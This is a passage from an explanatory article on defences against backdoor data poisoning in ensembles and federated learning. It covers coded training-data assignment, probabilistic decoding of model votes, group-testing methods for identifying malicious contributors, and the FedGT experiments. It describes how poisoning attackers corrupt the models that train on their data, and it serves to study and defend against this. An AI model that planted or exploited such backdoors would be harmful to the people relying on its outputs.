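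With a different design, the number of models can still grow linearly with the number of contributors. The defender can split 120 contributors into 24 groups of five and train five models per group, each on four of its members, as in the smaller half of the 12-model code. Exposing every model takes two attackers in each group, or 48 in total, so 120 models are enough to detect 40 attackers. Twice as many contributors would need twice as many models. To handle a larger share of attackers or train each model on more contributors, the defender uses larger groups. No design can achieve slower than linear growth, because k attackers can always expose k models by reaching one each. The drawback of this design is that each model's share of the data shrinks towards zero as the number of contributors grows, and with 120 contributors it is only 3.3%.

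If the share of attackers and the share of data per model are both fixed, the number of models grows exponentially with the number of contributors n, because k grows in proportion to n in the bound $(1-r/n)^{-k}$. Suppose that 10% of the contributors are malicious and each model is trained on half of the data. By Schönheim's bound, an ensemble needs at least 6 models for 20 contributors, 2,644 for 100, and about 4.6 million for 200. The lower bound applies to every detection code, so a better matrix cannot avoid this growth.

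### Total training cost

Training m models takes less than m times as long as training one model on all the data, because each is trained on only part of it. If training time is proportional to the amount of data and the n contributors supply equal amounts, training m models on data from r contributors each takes as long as training mr/n models on everyone's data.

Disjoint groups cost the same as a single full model, however many groups there are. Codes cost more:

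| Attackers | Design | Share of contributors per model | Models | Cost in full models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Disjoint groups, majority vote | 20% | 5 | 1 |
| 2 | Disjoint groups plus one full model | 33% | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | Four groups, a model for each pair | 50% | 6 | 3 |
| 2 | Geometric design for 25 contributors | 80% | 30 | 24 |
| 10 | Disjoint groups, majority vote | 4.8% | 21 | 1 |
| 10 | Disjoint groups plus one full model | 9.1% | 12 | 2 |
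| 10 | Binary-digit design for 1,024 contributors | 50% | 2,046 | 1,023 |

For designs with one full model, the table gives the share of contributors in each of the other models. These designs need the least training of the correction codes in the table. With ten attackers, using eleven disjoint groups and one full model puts 9.1% of contributors in each group, nearly double the share in a majority vote, but takes twice the training. Raising the share to 50% takes about 500 times as much training as this design.

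If each model leaves out one q-th of the contributors, where q is a whole number, Schönheim's bound implies a total cost of at least

$$q^k-1$$

full models. For 90% of the data and three attackers, this is 999. At 80%, it is 4 for one attacker, 24 for two and 124 for three. A high share of data is therefore affordable only against very few attackers.

Using fewer models does not always reduce training. For twelve contributors and four attackers, the 15-model code takes as much training as 15/3 = 5 models trained on everyone's data. The 13-model code takes the same amount, 12/3 + 1 = 5, because its extra model trains on everyone's data. The smaller code reduces only storage and the computation per query, since every model has to process each input. For that reason, the binary-digit design would need 2,046 predictions to classify one photograph.

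Qiao and colleagues suggest using models that need less compute or sharing parts of the computation among models. Sharing requires care, because a component trained on every contributor's data is exposed to every attacker and, if corrupted, could corrupt models that are clean according to the matrix.

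## How does the decoder handle models that make mistakes, and how did it perform?

Qiao and colleagues replaced exact decoding with a probabilistic decoder, which uses each model's usual error rates to choose the most probable label. In their experiments, ensembles built from designed codes lost little accuracy on clean data and did better than earlier designs when contributors held uneven mixes of classes. But a code designed to tolerate two attackers was reliable only against one.

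### One honest error

An exact decoder, such as the lookup table, assumes that clean models are always right. Qiao and colleagues illustrate the problem using the six-model code for two attackers, in which each model trains on one of the six pairs of four contributors. Suppose models 1 to 5 vote "speed limit" and model 6 votes "stop". The sign may be a stop sign, with contributors 1 and 2 having corrupted the first five votes, or it may be a speed-limit sign that model 6 misread without any attack. Both explanations fit all six votes, but the lookup table lists only the attack, so it always returns "stop" for these votes.

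This would make the table useless in practice. Suppose there are two labels and each model is right 90% of the time, with independent errors. On 53% of ordinary images, all six models are right. On 35%, exactly one model is wrong, and the table returns that model's answer. On another 10%, two models are wrong, which produces a four-to-two split that the table does not cover. A majority vote would be right on 98% of these images.

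More accurate models reduce the damage but don't remove it. If each model is right 99% of the time, exactly one of them will still be wrong on 5.7% of ordinary images, so the table would be wrong almost six times as often as any single model.

### Weighing the explanations

The probabilistic decoder considers every possible explanation of the votes and gives more weight to the likelier ones. It needs four estimates:

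- **A confusion matrix for each model.** For each true label, this table shows how often the model chooses each possible label. The defender measures it on clean validation data.
- **A prior probability of attack,** meaning the chance that an input contains a trigger, before anyone looks at the votes.
- **A success rate,** the probability that an exposed model gives the attackers' label on a triggered input.
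- **A distribution over the number of attackers,** for example that one and two are equally likely.

The defender doesn't know which models contain backdoors, but can still measure each model's confusion matrix, because a backdoored model behaves normally on images without a trigger. However, this requires labelled data that no attacker has touched, which Deep Partition Aggregation does not need. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025), a review of 183 papers on backdoor defences, describes access to such data as a standard assumption in the field.

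For each possible true label y, the decoder first calculates how likely the votes would be without an attack. Write $v_i$ for the vote of model i, and $C_i(v_i\mid y)$ for the probability, from its confusion matrix, that it votes this way when the true label is y. If the models err independently, these probabilities can be multiplied:

$$L_0(y)=\prod_{i=1}^{m}C_i(v_i\mid y).$$

It then does the same for each possible set of attackers A and each target label t. The code matrix shows which models A exposes. A clean model still follows its confusion matrix. An exposed model votes for t with probability s, the success rate, and otherwise behaves normally. The likelihood is therefore

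$$L(y,t,A)=\prod_{i\ \text{clean}}C_i(v_i\mid y)\prod_{i\ \text{exposed}}\Big(s\,\mathbf 1[v_i=t]+(1-s)\,C_i(v_i\mid y)\Big),$$

where the bracketed term is 1 if model i voted for t and 0 otherwise.

Finally, the decoder adds up the explanations for each label, weighted by how plausible they were beforehand. If π is the prior probability of attack, P(A) is the probability that the attackers are the set A, and all c − 1 wrong labels are equally likely targets, the total weight of label y is

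$$W(y)=P(y)\left[(1-\pi)\,L_0(y)+\pi\sum_{A}P(A)\sum_{t\neq y}\frac{L(y,t,A)}{c-1}\right].$$

Here P(y) is how common the label is. The decoder chooses the label with the largest weight.

### A worked example

In the earlier example, five models voted for "speed limit" and one for "stop". Suppose that both signs are equally common, clean models are right 90% of the time, backdoors always work, and 1% of inputs contain a trigger. Suppose also that if there is an attack, one and two attackers are equally likely. Each of the four possible single attackers then has a probability of 1/8, and each of the six possible pairs has a probability of 1/12.

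| Explanation | True label | Prior | Probability of these votes | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack, model 6 errs | Speed limit | 0.99 | 0.059 | 0.0585 |
| Contributors 1 and 2 attack | Stop | 0.01 × 1/12 | 0.9 | 0.00075 |
| Contributor 1 or 2 attacks alone, two clean models err | Stop | 0.01 × 1/8 each | 0.009 each | 0.00002 |
| No attack, models 1 to 5 err | Stop | 0.99 | 0.000009 | 0.00001 |

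No other explanation fits, because contributors 3 and 4 both supply training data to model 6, which would have voted with the attackers if either were malicious. "Speed limit" has 98.7% of the total weight, so the decoder follows the majority.

The decoder would trust the lone "stop" vote only if the prior probability of attack exceeded 43%. With models that are right 99% of the time, the threshold falls to about 10%, because a lone error is less common. But a defender who sets the prior above the threshold will also overrule the majority whenever a single model errs on an ordinary image, which happens on 35% of images with the less accurate models and 5.7% with the more accurate ones.

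A single attacker is much easier to recognise. Suppose models 1, 2 and 3 vote "speed limit" and models 4, 5 and 6 vote "stop". The "speed limit" votes match contributor 1's column exactly. Three clean models would rarely err together by chance, so even with a prior of 1%, "stop" gets 69% of the weight. With ten equally likely classes and errors spread evenly among them, this rises to 99%, because three independent errors would rarely produce the same wrong label.

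This works only if the votes match the matrix. If models 1, 2 and 5 oppose models 3, 4 and 6, the split is also three to three, but no set of attackers would produce it, so both labels get the same weight.

### Running time

There are roughly $n^k$ possible sets of up to k attackers. For each set, the decoder considers every combination of c possible true labels and c possible targets, and multiplies m probabilities for each combination. The running time is therefore $O(n^k m c^2)$.

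For 12 contributors, two attackers, six models and ten classes, checking every possible set of attackers takes about 47,000 multiplications per image, which is trivial compared with running the six networks. For 100 contributors and ten attackers, there are about 17 trillion possible sets of exactly ten, so checking them all is impractical.

Grouping contributors reduces the decoder's work because members of the same group have identical columns. With 12 contributors in four groups, the decoder needs to consider only 11 patterns of exposed models instead of 79 sets of attackers. The decoder in *FedGT*, the group-testing method, takes a different shortcut by going through the contributors one at a time and tracking only which test groups are already exposed. With 15 contributors and eight test groups, this leaves at most 256 states at each step, compared with 32,768 possible sets of attackers.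 The same shortcut would work for votes, but only for small ensembles, because the number of states can double with each added model.

### Clean models often make the same errors

Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if clean models err independently once the true label is known, and image classifiers usually don't. Meding, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues (2021), in *Trivial or impossible*, compared 13 networks on ImageNet, varying features such as the architecture, the random starting values and the sample of training images. The networks were right about 69% of the time on average, but all 13 misclassified the same 14.3% of the validation images. If their errors had been independent and all images equally difficult, all 13 would have been wrong on fewer than one image in a million.

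Meding and colleagues also measured error consistency, which is 0 if two models err together only as often as chance predicts and 1 if they always err on the same images. It was around 0.7 whichever feature they changed, even when the networks trained on disjoint samples. They found similarly high values on CIFAR-100, a harder variant of CIFAR-10.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how much this matters. If two models have error rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ and their errors have correlation ρ, both are wrong with probability

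$$p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

If two models each err 10% of the time and their errors are independent, both err together 1% of the time. With a correlation of 0.7, this rises to 7.3%. (When the error rates are equal, error consistency and correlation are the same number.) At that correlation, a decoder that assumes independence would underestimate shared errors by a factor of about seven for a pair of models, and by more for larger groups.

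The decoder can mistake an unusual image for an attack. Suppose that only contributor 1 has photographed stop signs at night. On a night-time stop sign without a trigger, models 1, 2 and 3, which train on contributor 1's data, vote "stop", while the other three vote "speed limit". An attack by contributor 1 on a speed-limit sign would produce the same votes. The decoder would probably treat contributor 1 as malicious and choose the wrong label, although contributor 1 is honest and supplied the only useful data.

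Confusion matrices solve part of this problem. If models 4, 5 and 6 had never seen a stop sign, the validation data would show that they always misread stop signs, and the decoder would account for it. But a confusion matrix averages over all the images in a class. If those models recognise most stop signs and fail only at night, their matrices show low error rates but not that the models fail together. A defender could look for shared failures by counting how often pairs of models err on the same validation images.

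Models that err together may also choose the same wrong label, which makes the votes look even more like an attack. The best evidence for this comes from language models, though many of these were developed by separate companies, unlike the models in a coded ensemble. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random guesses. More accurate models agreed more often. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but their majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

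Shared errors can also hide an attack. If two attackers leave only one clean model and the image is hard for every model, the true label may get no votes. The decoder can then recover that label only if the confusion matrices happen to indicate it.

*FedGT* makes a similar assumption, that each group's test has a 5% chance of being wrong, independently of the other tests. Its decoder worked about equally well in simulations with true error rates from 1% to 20%. This shows that the defender does not need to know the rate precisely, but the decoder might still do worse if errors are correlated. In the experiments with real models, the tests were wrong 5.4% of the time on MNIST, 9.2% on CIFAR-10 and 19.5% on a set of skin images from different sources. On the skin images, some honest contributors had such unusual data that groups including them looked poisoned.

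### The correction experiments

Qiao and colleagues tested the probabilistic decoder on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They divided each dataset among 12 contributors and tested three levels of unevenness in the mix of classes. Between zero and three contributors were malicious, and each attacker poisoned 5% of its own data. They compared six code matrices and ran each setting five times.

Qiao and colleagues used disjoint groups to represent the existing approach. For random matrices, they compared a majority vote with the probabilistic decoder. This comparison separates the effect of the decoder from that of the matrix. The designed codes were both built by column duplication, with the six-model code meant to tolerate two attackers and the 15-model code meant to tolerate four.

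Majority voting on random matrices did poorly when each model was trained on data from more contributors than the majority limit allows. A probabilistic decoder can still help in this case because it uses the pattern of votes as well as the count.

No decoder can compensate for an assignment matrix that leaves no clean models. If six models each draw six of the 12 contributors at random, the data from a given pair of attackers has a 21% chance of reaching all six models. On average, this happens for about 14 of the 66 possible pairs. It happens for none of them in the designed six-model code.

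On clean data, the designed codes reduced accuracy only slightly. This needed testing because a decoder that can overrule the majority might do so even when there is no attack. The designed codes helped most when the contributors' data were uneven, which is when disjoint groups lose the most accuracy. Under attack, they significantly outperformed the existing ways of choosing subsets.

The six-model code was reliable against only one attacker, though it was designed to tolerate two. The table suggests why by showing how many models are clean when every attacker is in a different group. It also includes three disjoint groups of four contributors for comparison.

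| Attackers | Three disjoint groups | Six-model code | 15-model code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 6 | 15 |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 10 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

With one attacker, the six-model code has three clean models, which all vote for the true label. With two attackers, it usually has only one clean model, and the votes look the same as if that model had made a mistake. As the worked example shows, the decoder then picks the majority label unless attacks are common or the models are very accurate.

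A defender with imperfect models should therefore use a code designed for more attackers than it expects. With two attackers, the 15-model code leaves six clean models, which are much less likely to all make the same mistake. The drawbacks are that each model gets less data and total training increases by two-thirds.

### How strong is the evidence?

The experiments show that the method can work when its assumptions hold, but they tested only small image classifiers from 2021 and one family of backdoor attacks. The attackers also behaved as the decoder expects and did not deliberately spare any of the models they could reach.

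Such limits are common in this field. Abad and colleagues found that over 73% of backdoor defences had been tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, mostly against simple, visible triggers. Only about 58% of the papers considered an attacker who adapts to the defence. Qiao and colleagues did measure what their defence does when there is no attack, which most papers do not discuss.

Results on small datasets often fail to carry over to larger ones. Abad and colleagues ran more than 3,000 experiments with 16 defences, and on ImageNet only one defence blocked the attacks while keeping accuracy high. The others either let the attacks through or ruined the model. These experiments don't directly test a coded ensemble, whose clean models have never seen the attackers' data and so are safe from any kind of trigger. But the decoder also needs backdoors to work in nearly all the models trained on the attackers'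 data, and a subtler attack might work in fewer of them.

The amount of poison matters for the same reason. If all contributors supply equal amounts of data, an attacker who poisons 5% of its own data poisons 0.8% of the training set of a model with six contributors, and 1.25% with four. Both figures are close to 1%, which is one of the two most common poisoning rates in the literature, along with 5%, according to Abad and colleagues. An attacker who used less poison might corrupt some exposed models and miss others.

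There were also only five runs, which cover at most five of the 66 pairs of attackers if each run uses one pair. This matters less for a designed code, whose groups are interchangeable, than for a random matrix, in which some pairs are much more dangerous than others. But when data are uneven, it also matters which contributors remain honest, because the clean models depend on their data.

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a replication of these experiments or an extension of the decoder. *Contributor-Aware Defenses Against Adversarial Backdoor Attacks* (2022) addresses the same situation without a code, keeping each contributor's labelled data separate and training one model per contributor. *FedGT* is closer in method, since it uses overlapping groups and a decoder that allows for errors. It tests each group's combined model on validation data during training, rather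 than decoding votes on individual inputs, and the server then removes the contributors that the decoder identifies as malicious. Its experiments involved 15 and 30 contributors.

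## Can the pattern of votes show which contributors are malicious?

The votes on a triggered input can identify the attackers if no two sets of at most k contributors expose exactly the same set of models. Qiao and colleagues call a correction code with this property a tracking code. In their tests with 16 contributors, two of them attackers, such a code identified an average of 1.99 attackers on MNIST and 1.72 on CIFAR-10. Tracking requires more models than correction, and it works best when each model trains on data from only a small share of the contributors. Like correction, it relies on full corruption.

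### One attacker

A lone attacker corrupts exactly the models with a 1 in its column, so the defender tries to identify the attacker by looking for the column that matches the votes. No two columns may be identical, because the defender could not tell those contributors apart. As in any correction code, no column may be all ones and no two may be complementary. A column of all zeros would leave that contributor's data unused.

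There are $2^m$ possible columns for m models. Without the all-zeros and all-ones columns, $2^m-2$ remain. They form complementary pairs, and the matrix can use only one column from each pair. So m models can track one attacker among at most

$$2^{m-1}-1$$

contributors. That is 3 contributors for three models, 7 for four, 15 for five and 511 for ten.

With four models and seven contributors, the matrix must take one column from every pair. To give the models as much data as possible, the defender picks the column with more ones. In three of the pairs both columns have two ones, and there the defender can pick the column that includes model 1:

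$$H_{\text{track}}=\begin{array}{l|ccccccc}\text{model 1}&0&1&1&1&1&1&1\\\text{model 2}&1&0&1&1&1&0&0\\\text{model 3}&1&1&0&1&0&1&0\\\text{model 4}&1&1&1&0&0&0&1\end{array}$$

Model 1 trains on six contributors and the others on four, so the data utilisation ratio is 4/7, or 57%.

Suppose models 1 and 3 vote "speed limit" and models 2 and 4 vote "stop". Contributor 6 has the column (1, 0, 1, 0), and no contributor has the column (0, 1, 0, 1). Contributor 6 is therefore the attacker, and the sign is a stop sign.

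Four models can split into two groups in seven ways, and each split matches a different contributor, so the decoder cannot distinguish a model's ordinary error from an attack. If nobody attacks but model 4 misclassifies the sign, the votes match contributor 4's column, and the decoder wrongly identifies contributor 4 as malicious. A fifth model would help, because seven contributors would then account for only 7 of the 15 possible splits.

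A second attacker can also cause a false identification. Together, contributors 5 and 6 expose models 1, 2 and 3, which is contributor 4's signature. The decoder still outputs the right label, but it identifies contributor 4, who is innocent, as malicious.

Attackers who work separately don't cause this confusion. Qiao and colleagues point out that k includes only attackers who share a trigger. Even if all seven contributors planted backdoors with different triggers, each trigger would still split the votes according to a single column.

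### Blood tests and library cards

Finding several attackers at once resembles an older problem in medical screening. In 1943, when the US Army had to screen large numbers of conscripts for syphilis, Robert Dorfman proposed mixing blood from several soldiers and testing the mixture (Aldridge, Johnson and Scarlett, 2019, *Group Testing*). A negative result clears everyone in the group, and a positive one means that at least one soldier is infected. In an ensemble, each model corresponds to a mixture and each contributor to a soldier.

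Group testing can be adaptive, with each group depending on earlier results, or nonadaptive, with all groups fixed in advance. A coded ensemble is nonadaptive, because the defender trains all models before anyone shows them a trigger.

The matrices come from library science. Kautz and Singleton's *Nonrandom Binary Superimposed Codes* (1964) describes filing systems with one card per document and notches along the card's edge. Each subject term had its own pattern of notches, and a card carried the Boolean sum of its terms' patterns, meaning it had a notch wherever any of them did. To find the documents on a subject, the searcher raised small bars under the stack at that term's positions. Cards with notches at all those positions stayed in place, and the bars lifted the rest. Sometimes the notches for a card's other terms covered the pattern, and the search returned an irrelevant card, known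 as a false drop. The patterns in use were random, so false drops could not be ruled out. Kautz and Singleton designed patterns that prevent them, provided that no card has more than a set number of terms.

They defined two properties that are now standard in group testing under other names. A matrix is separable if different sets of at most k columns always have different sums:

$$s(A)\neq s(B)\quad\text{for all different sets }A\text{ and }B\text{ of at most }k\text{ contributors.}$$

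A matrix is disjunct if no sum of k columns covers another column. In an ensemble, this means every honest contributor supplies data to at least one clean model.

With a disjunct matrix, decoding is easy because a defender who knows which models are clean can clear everyone who contributed to one of them and identify everyone else as an attacker. If the matrix is only separable, the defender may have to search through the possible sets of attackers.

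Every disjunct matrix is separable. If two different sets A and B had the same sum, some contributor would belong to only one of them, say A. The sum of B would then cover that contributor's column, which a disjunct matrix rules out. Conversely, a matrix that is separable for k attackers is disjunct for k − 1, because if the sum of k − 1 columns covered another column, adding that column's contributor would not change the sum. *Improved Lower Bounds for Strongly Separable Matrices and Related Combinatorial Structures* (2021) sets out these relations along with an intermediate property.

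The smallest detection codes are already disjunct, because the model that leaves out exactly the k attackers trains on every honest contributor. The six-model code for four contributors can therefore identify up to two attackers.

When contributors have identical columns in the assignment matrix, the votes can reveal which group contains an attacker but not which member it is. Qiao and colleagues tried to track attackers with their six correction matrices. With one attacker, the decoder found an average of 0.2 attackers and wrongly accused 0.8 innocent contributors, and with two attackers, it found 0.5 and wrongly accused 1.1.

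### How many tests does identification take?

Identifying the attackers requires each possible set of them to produce a different pattern of results, and $m$ tests have only $2^m$ possible patterns. For up to ten attackers among 100 contributors, there are about 19 trillion possible sets, so identification takes at least 45 tests. In general, identifying up to $k$ attackers among $n$ contributors takes at least about $k\log_2(n/k)$ tests.

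Qiao and colleagues quote a lower bound of the same kind, of order k log n, for separable matrices. The bound is correct but weak, because the minimum grows almost with the square of the number of attackers:

| What the defender wants | Tests, up to a constant factor |
|---|---|
| Certain identification, lower bound | $k^2\log n/\log k$ |
| Certain identification, known constructions | $k^2\log n$ |
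| Identification with a small chance of error | $k\log n$ |

Aldridge and colleagues attribute the first bound, for disjunct matrices, to Ruszinkó and Füredi. It holds when n is large and k grows more slowly than the square root of n. A separable matrix is disjunct for one attacker fewer, so the same order applies to separable matrices. *Almost Separable Matrices* (2014) states this directly.

With few contributors, grouping them may save few tests. Testing each of $n$ contributors separately always works and takes $n$ tests. Shangguan and Ge (2015), in *New bounds on the number of tests for disjunct matrices*, proved that a disjunct matrix for $k$ attackers that uses fewer than $n$ tests still needs at least about $0.864k^2$ of them. A separable matrix for ten attackers is disjunct for nine, so with 100 contributors it needs more than 70 tests and saves fewer than 30.

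Finding a small number of attackers takes far fewer tests. One construction in *Improved Combinatorial Group Testing Algorithms for Real-World Problem Sizes* uses 65 tests to find up to two defective items (here, attackers) among 1,023.

*On the Optimality of the Kautz-Singleton Construction in Probabilistic Group Testing* (Inan, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) gives the order k log n in the last row of the table for attackers who are in random positions and make up a shrinking share of the contributors. Whether that guarantee is good enough depends on what the attackers know. Aldridge and colleagues relate identification with certainty to an adversary who sees the matrix and then chooses whom to infect. An attacker who knows the matrix and can pick which accounts to take over is such an adversary. But if the defender shuffles the contributors among the columns after the set of compromised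 accounts is fixed, the attackers are in random positions and the weaker guarantee applies.

### Stacking two matrices

Unlike a blood test, a vote does not show by itself whether a model is exposed. A correction code settles that question, and each vote then becomes a test result. Qiao and colleagues therefore stack a correction code $H_1$ on a separable matrix $H_2$:

$$H=\begin{pmatrix}H_1\\H_2\end{pmatrix}.$$

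Votes from the models in the upper rows are used to recover the true label, and votes from those in the lower rows are used to identify the attackers. If every model in both parts trains on data from at least r contributors, the result is a tracking code with row weight r. The paper's example for eight contributors and two attackers has 11 models, four for correction and seven for tracking.

Kautz and Singleton give a separable matrix of the right size for the lower part. Turned so that models are rows, it is:

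$$H_2=\begin{array}{l|cccccccc}\text{model 1}&1&1&0&0&0&0&0&0\\\text{model 2}&1&0&1&0&0&0&0&0\\\text{model 3}&0&1&0&1&0&1&0&0\\\text{model 4}&0&0&0&1&1&0&0&0\\\text{model 5}&0&0&1&0&1&0&1&0\\\text{model 6}&0&0&0&0&0&1&0&1\\\text{model 7}&0&0&0&0&0&0&1&1\end{array}$$

Suppose models 1 to 4 are exposed and models 5 to 7 are clean. Contributors 3, 5, 6, 7 and 8 each supply data to a clean model, so they are innocent. Of the remaining contributors 1, 2 and 4, only 1 and 4 together reach all four exposed models, so they are the attackers. Contributor 2 is honest, although both of its models are exposed. With a disjunct matrix, an honest contributor's models could not all be exposed, so the defender would not need to check combinations of contributors.

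Two attackers reach at most four of the seven models in this matrix, so the matrix is already a detection code. Adding one model trained on data from all eight contributors makes it a correction code. Eight models can therefore replace the 11 in the published example.

### Heavy models make poor tests

The seven tracking models each train on data from only two or three of the eight contributors. Efficient group testing typically uses such small groups, but they conflict with the aim of giving every model plenty of data.

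A test gives the most information when positive and negative results are equally likely. In the most efficient random designs that Aldridge and colleagues describe, about half of the tests come out positive. For an ensemble, this means half of the models are exposed, which happens when each model trains on a share $1-2^{-1/k}$ of the contributors. This share is also the limit for a majority vote. Above it, most models are exposed whoever the attackers are, so each vote gives less information about who they are.

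Information theory puts a number on the loss. If a model is clean with probability $q=(1-r/n)^k$, its vote carries at most

$$h(q)=-q\log_2 q-(1-q)\log_2(1-q)$$

bits of information about the attackers. When q is at most one half, tracking therefore takes at least $\log_2\binom nk/h(q)$ models. For two attackers among 100 contributors, this gives:

| Share of contributors per model | Chance that a model is clean | Bits per vote | Fewest models |
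|---|---|---|---|
| 29% | 50% | 1.00 | 13 |
| 50% | 25% | 0.81 | 16 |
| 80% | 4% | 0.24 | 51 |
| 90% | 1% | 0.08 | 152 |

Actual codes may need more. Detection alone takes 6 models at 50% and 30 at 80%.

The defender could avoid the conflict by training the light models only after an attack. If a correction code has exposed an attack and the defender has kept the triggered image, the defender can train a new model on data from half of the contributors and show it the image. If the model gives the attackers' label, that half contains an attacker; otherwise the other half does. Repeating this on the half that contains an attacker finds one attacker among 100 contributors with at most seven new models. Each model trains on data from about half as many contributors as the one before, so training all seven takes about as much compute as training one model on everyone's data. For k attackers, the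 search takes about $k\log_2 n$ models. It works only if the defender holds the data, because in federated training an attacker could behave honestly the second time.

### The 2021 tracking results

To name the attackers, the probabilistic decoder compares all the possible sets. In the notation used for correction, it chooses the set A with the largest value of

$$P(A)\sum_{y}\sum_{t}L(y,t,A),$$

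where P(A) is the prior probability of the set and L is the likelihood of the votes for true label y and target label t. Qiao and colleagues treated zero, one, two and three attackers as equally likely. There are 16 possible single attackers but 120 possible pairs, so any particular pair starts out 7.5 times less likely than any particular single attacker. The decoder therefore prefers the smallest set that explains the votes.

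The experiments used two codes for 16 contributors. One tracks a single attacker and gives each model at least 11 contributors. Tracking one attacker requires at least six models, and no six-model design can guarantee more than 11 contributors per model. The other code tracks two attackers but guarantees each model only four contributors, or 25%. The table gives averages over ten runs.

| Code | Attackers | MNIST: found | MNIST: falsely accused | CIFAR-10: found | CIFAR-10: falsely accused |
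|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-attacker | 1 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| One-attacker | 2 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| One-attacker | 3 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Two-attacker | 1 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.83 | 0.38 |
| Two-attacker | 2 | 1.99 | 0.01 | 1.72 | 0.26 |
| Two-attacker | 3 | 2.68 | 0.31 | 2.36 | 0.36 |

The one-attacker code worked almost perfectly against a single attacker but failed badly against two. With two attackers, the decoder named one contributor on average, and that contributor was innocent 71% of the time on MNIST and 82% on CIFAR-10, compared with 87.5% for a random guess. This is probably because two attackers together can match someone else's signature, as in the seven-contributor code.

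The two-attacker code performed much better when there was one attacker more than it was designed for. A separable matrix guarantees that every pair has a unique sum, and many sets of three may also have unique sums. On CIFAR-10, however, the decoder wrongly flagged an average of 0.38 contributors when there was only one attacker. The models make more mistakes on CIFAR-10, and a mistaken vote can make one attacker look like two.

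All of these tests used contributors with similar data. If their data differed more, false accusations would probably be more common, for the same reason that the decoder can mistake a night-time stop sign for an attack. As in the correction experiments, the attackers did not try to mislead the decoder.

### Group testing when the server cannot see individual updates

In federated learning, a server that sees each contributor's model may be able to reconstruct some of the private data it was trained on. Secure aggregation prevents this cryptographically by revealing only the combined model. But it also protects attackers because, as *Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection* (2026) notes, the server can't inspect individual updates.

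*FedGT* proposes a compromise in which the server places the contributors in overlapping groups and runs secure aggregation within each group, so it sees and tests one combined model per group. With groups of one, this would be ordinary federated learning, and with a single group of everyone it would be full secure aggregation.

The groups in *FedGT* come from the parity-check matrix of an error-correcting code. Normally, each row of such a matrix lists some bits of a message whose sum must be even. When noise flips a few bits, some of these checks fail, and the pattern of failures shows which bits to correct. *FedGT* replaces bits with contributors and checks with groups. Unlike two flipped bits in the same check, two attackers in the same group do not cancel out. The main experiments put 15 contributors into eight overlapping groups of four.

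Eight tests cannot always identify three attackers among 15 contributors, because there are 455 possible groups of three and only 256 possible patterns of test results. With more than two attackers, the decoder can only find the most likely attackers, even if the tests make no errors.

The tests can also be wrong. The server measures how well each group's model performs on 100 validation images. It also reduces part of the model's last layer to a single number, which tends to be similar for groups with the same number of attackers. It then clusters the groups using both numbers. It treats the groups in the cluster with the best average performance as clean and all other groups as contaminated.

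The decoder has to turn these results into a probability for each contributor. It goes through the contributors one at a time, using the forward-backward algorithm. Let σ be the pattern of groups contaminated so far. The forward pass computes $\alpha_{j-1}(\sigma)$, the probability that the first j − 1 contributors have contaminated exactly the groups in σ. The backward pass starts from the test results and computes $\beta_j(\sigma)$, the probability of seeing those results if the groups in σ are contaminated after contributor j. If δ is the prior probability that a contributor is malicious and $h_j$ is contributor j's column, then

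$$\Pr(j\text{ malicious, results})=\delta\sum_{\sigma}\alpha_{j-1}(\sigma)\,\beta_j(\sigma\vee h_j),$$

$$\Pr(j\text{ honest, results})=(1-\delta)\sum_{\sigma}\alpha_{j-1}(\sigma)\,\beta_j(\sigma).$$

The ratio of the two shows how suspicious contributor j is. The server can then apply a threshold rule, which removes every contributor whose ratio exceeds a certain level, or a count rule, which estimates the number of attackers from the number of clean groups and removes that many of the most suspicious contributors.

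Overlapping groups create a privacy risk. If one group contains contributors 1, 2 and 3 and another contains contributors 1, 2, 3 and 4, the server can subtract the first sum from the second to obtain contributor 4's model. *FedGT* measures this risk by the fewest contributors whose models can remain mixed together after the server adds and subtracts the group sums in any proportions. This number is the minimum distance of the code that the rows of the matrix generate, and privacy is the same as for secure aggregation among that many contributors. For the 15-contributor design, the number is four, so the server cannot isolate a combination of fewer than four contributors' models.

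### What the group tests achieved

In the main experiment on CIFAR-10, attackers labelled their pictures of horses as deer. The table gives the percentage of horses that the final model classified as deer. The geometric median is an alternative defence that also works with secure aggregation but does not identify attackers.

| Attackers among 15 | No defence | Geometric median | Count rule | Threshold rule | Attackers known and removed |
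|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.7 | 5.4 | 4.8 | 4.4 | 3.4 |
| 3 | 17.6 | 11.1 | 4.3 | 4.9 | 3.6 |
| 5 | 38.4 | 25.2 | 18.6 | 5.3 | 3.7 |

The threshold rule blocked this attack almost as well as if the server had known who the attackers were. But with five attackers, overall accuracy was 76.5%, compared with 78.1% without a defence, probably because the rule also removed honest contributors.

The threshold rule did even more harm on the skin images, where attackers labelled melanomas as moles. With five attackers, it reduced balanced accuracy, which is accuracy averaged over the classes, from 60.3% to 54.9%. The count rule raised it slightly to 61.4% and cut the share of melanomas classified as moles from 38.7% to 22.7%. Even with no attackers, that share fell from 25.9% to 16.1% in a single run, because the server had removed honest contributors whose unusual data made the model worse.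 A hospital with unusual patients might still object to being treated as an attacker.

The geometric median did slightly better against attackers who shifted every label by one. With five such attackers, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 49.1% without a defence, 76.8% with the threshold rule and 78.5% with the geometric median. But group testing needed less communication. The server tested the groups only once, which took about twice the communication of a normal round, while the geometric median takes about three times as much in every round. In a larger experiment with 30 contributors, six attackers and 12 groups of six, the threshold rule again came close to removing exactly the attackers when they targeted one class.

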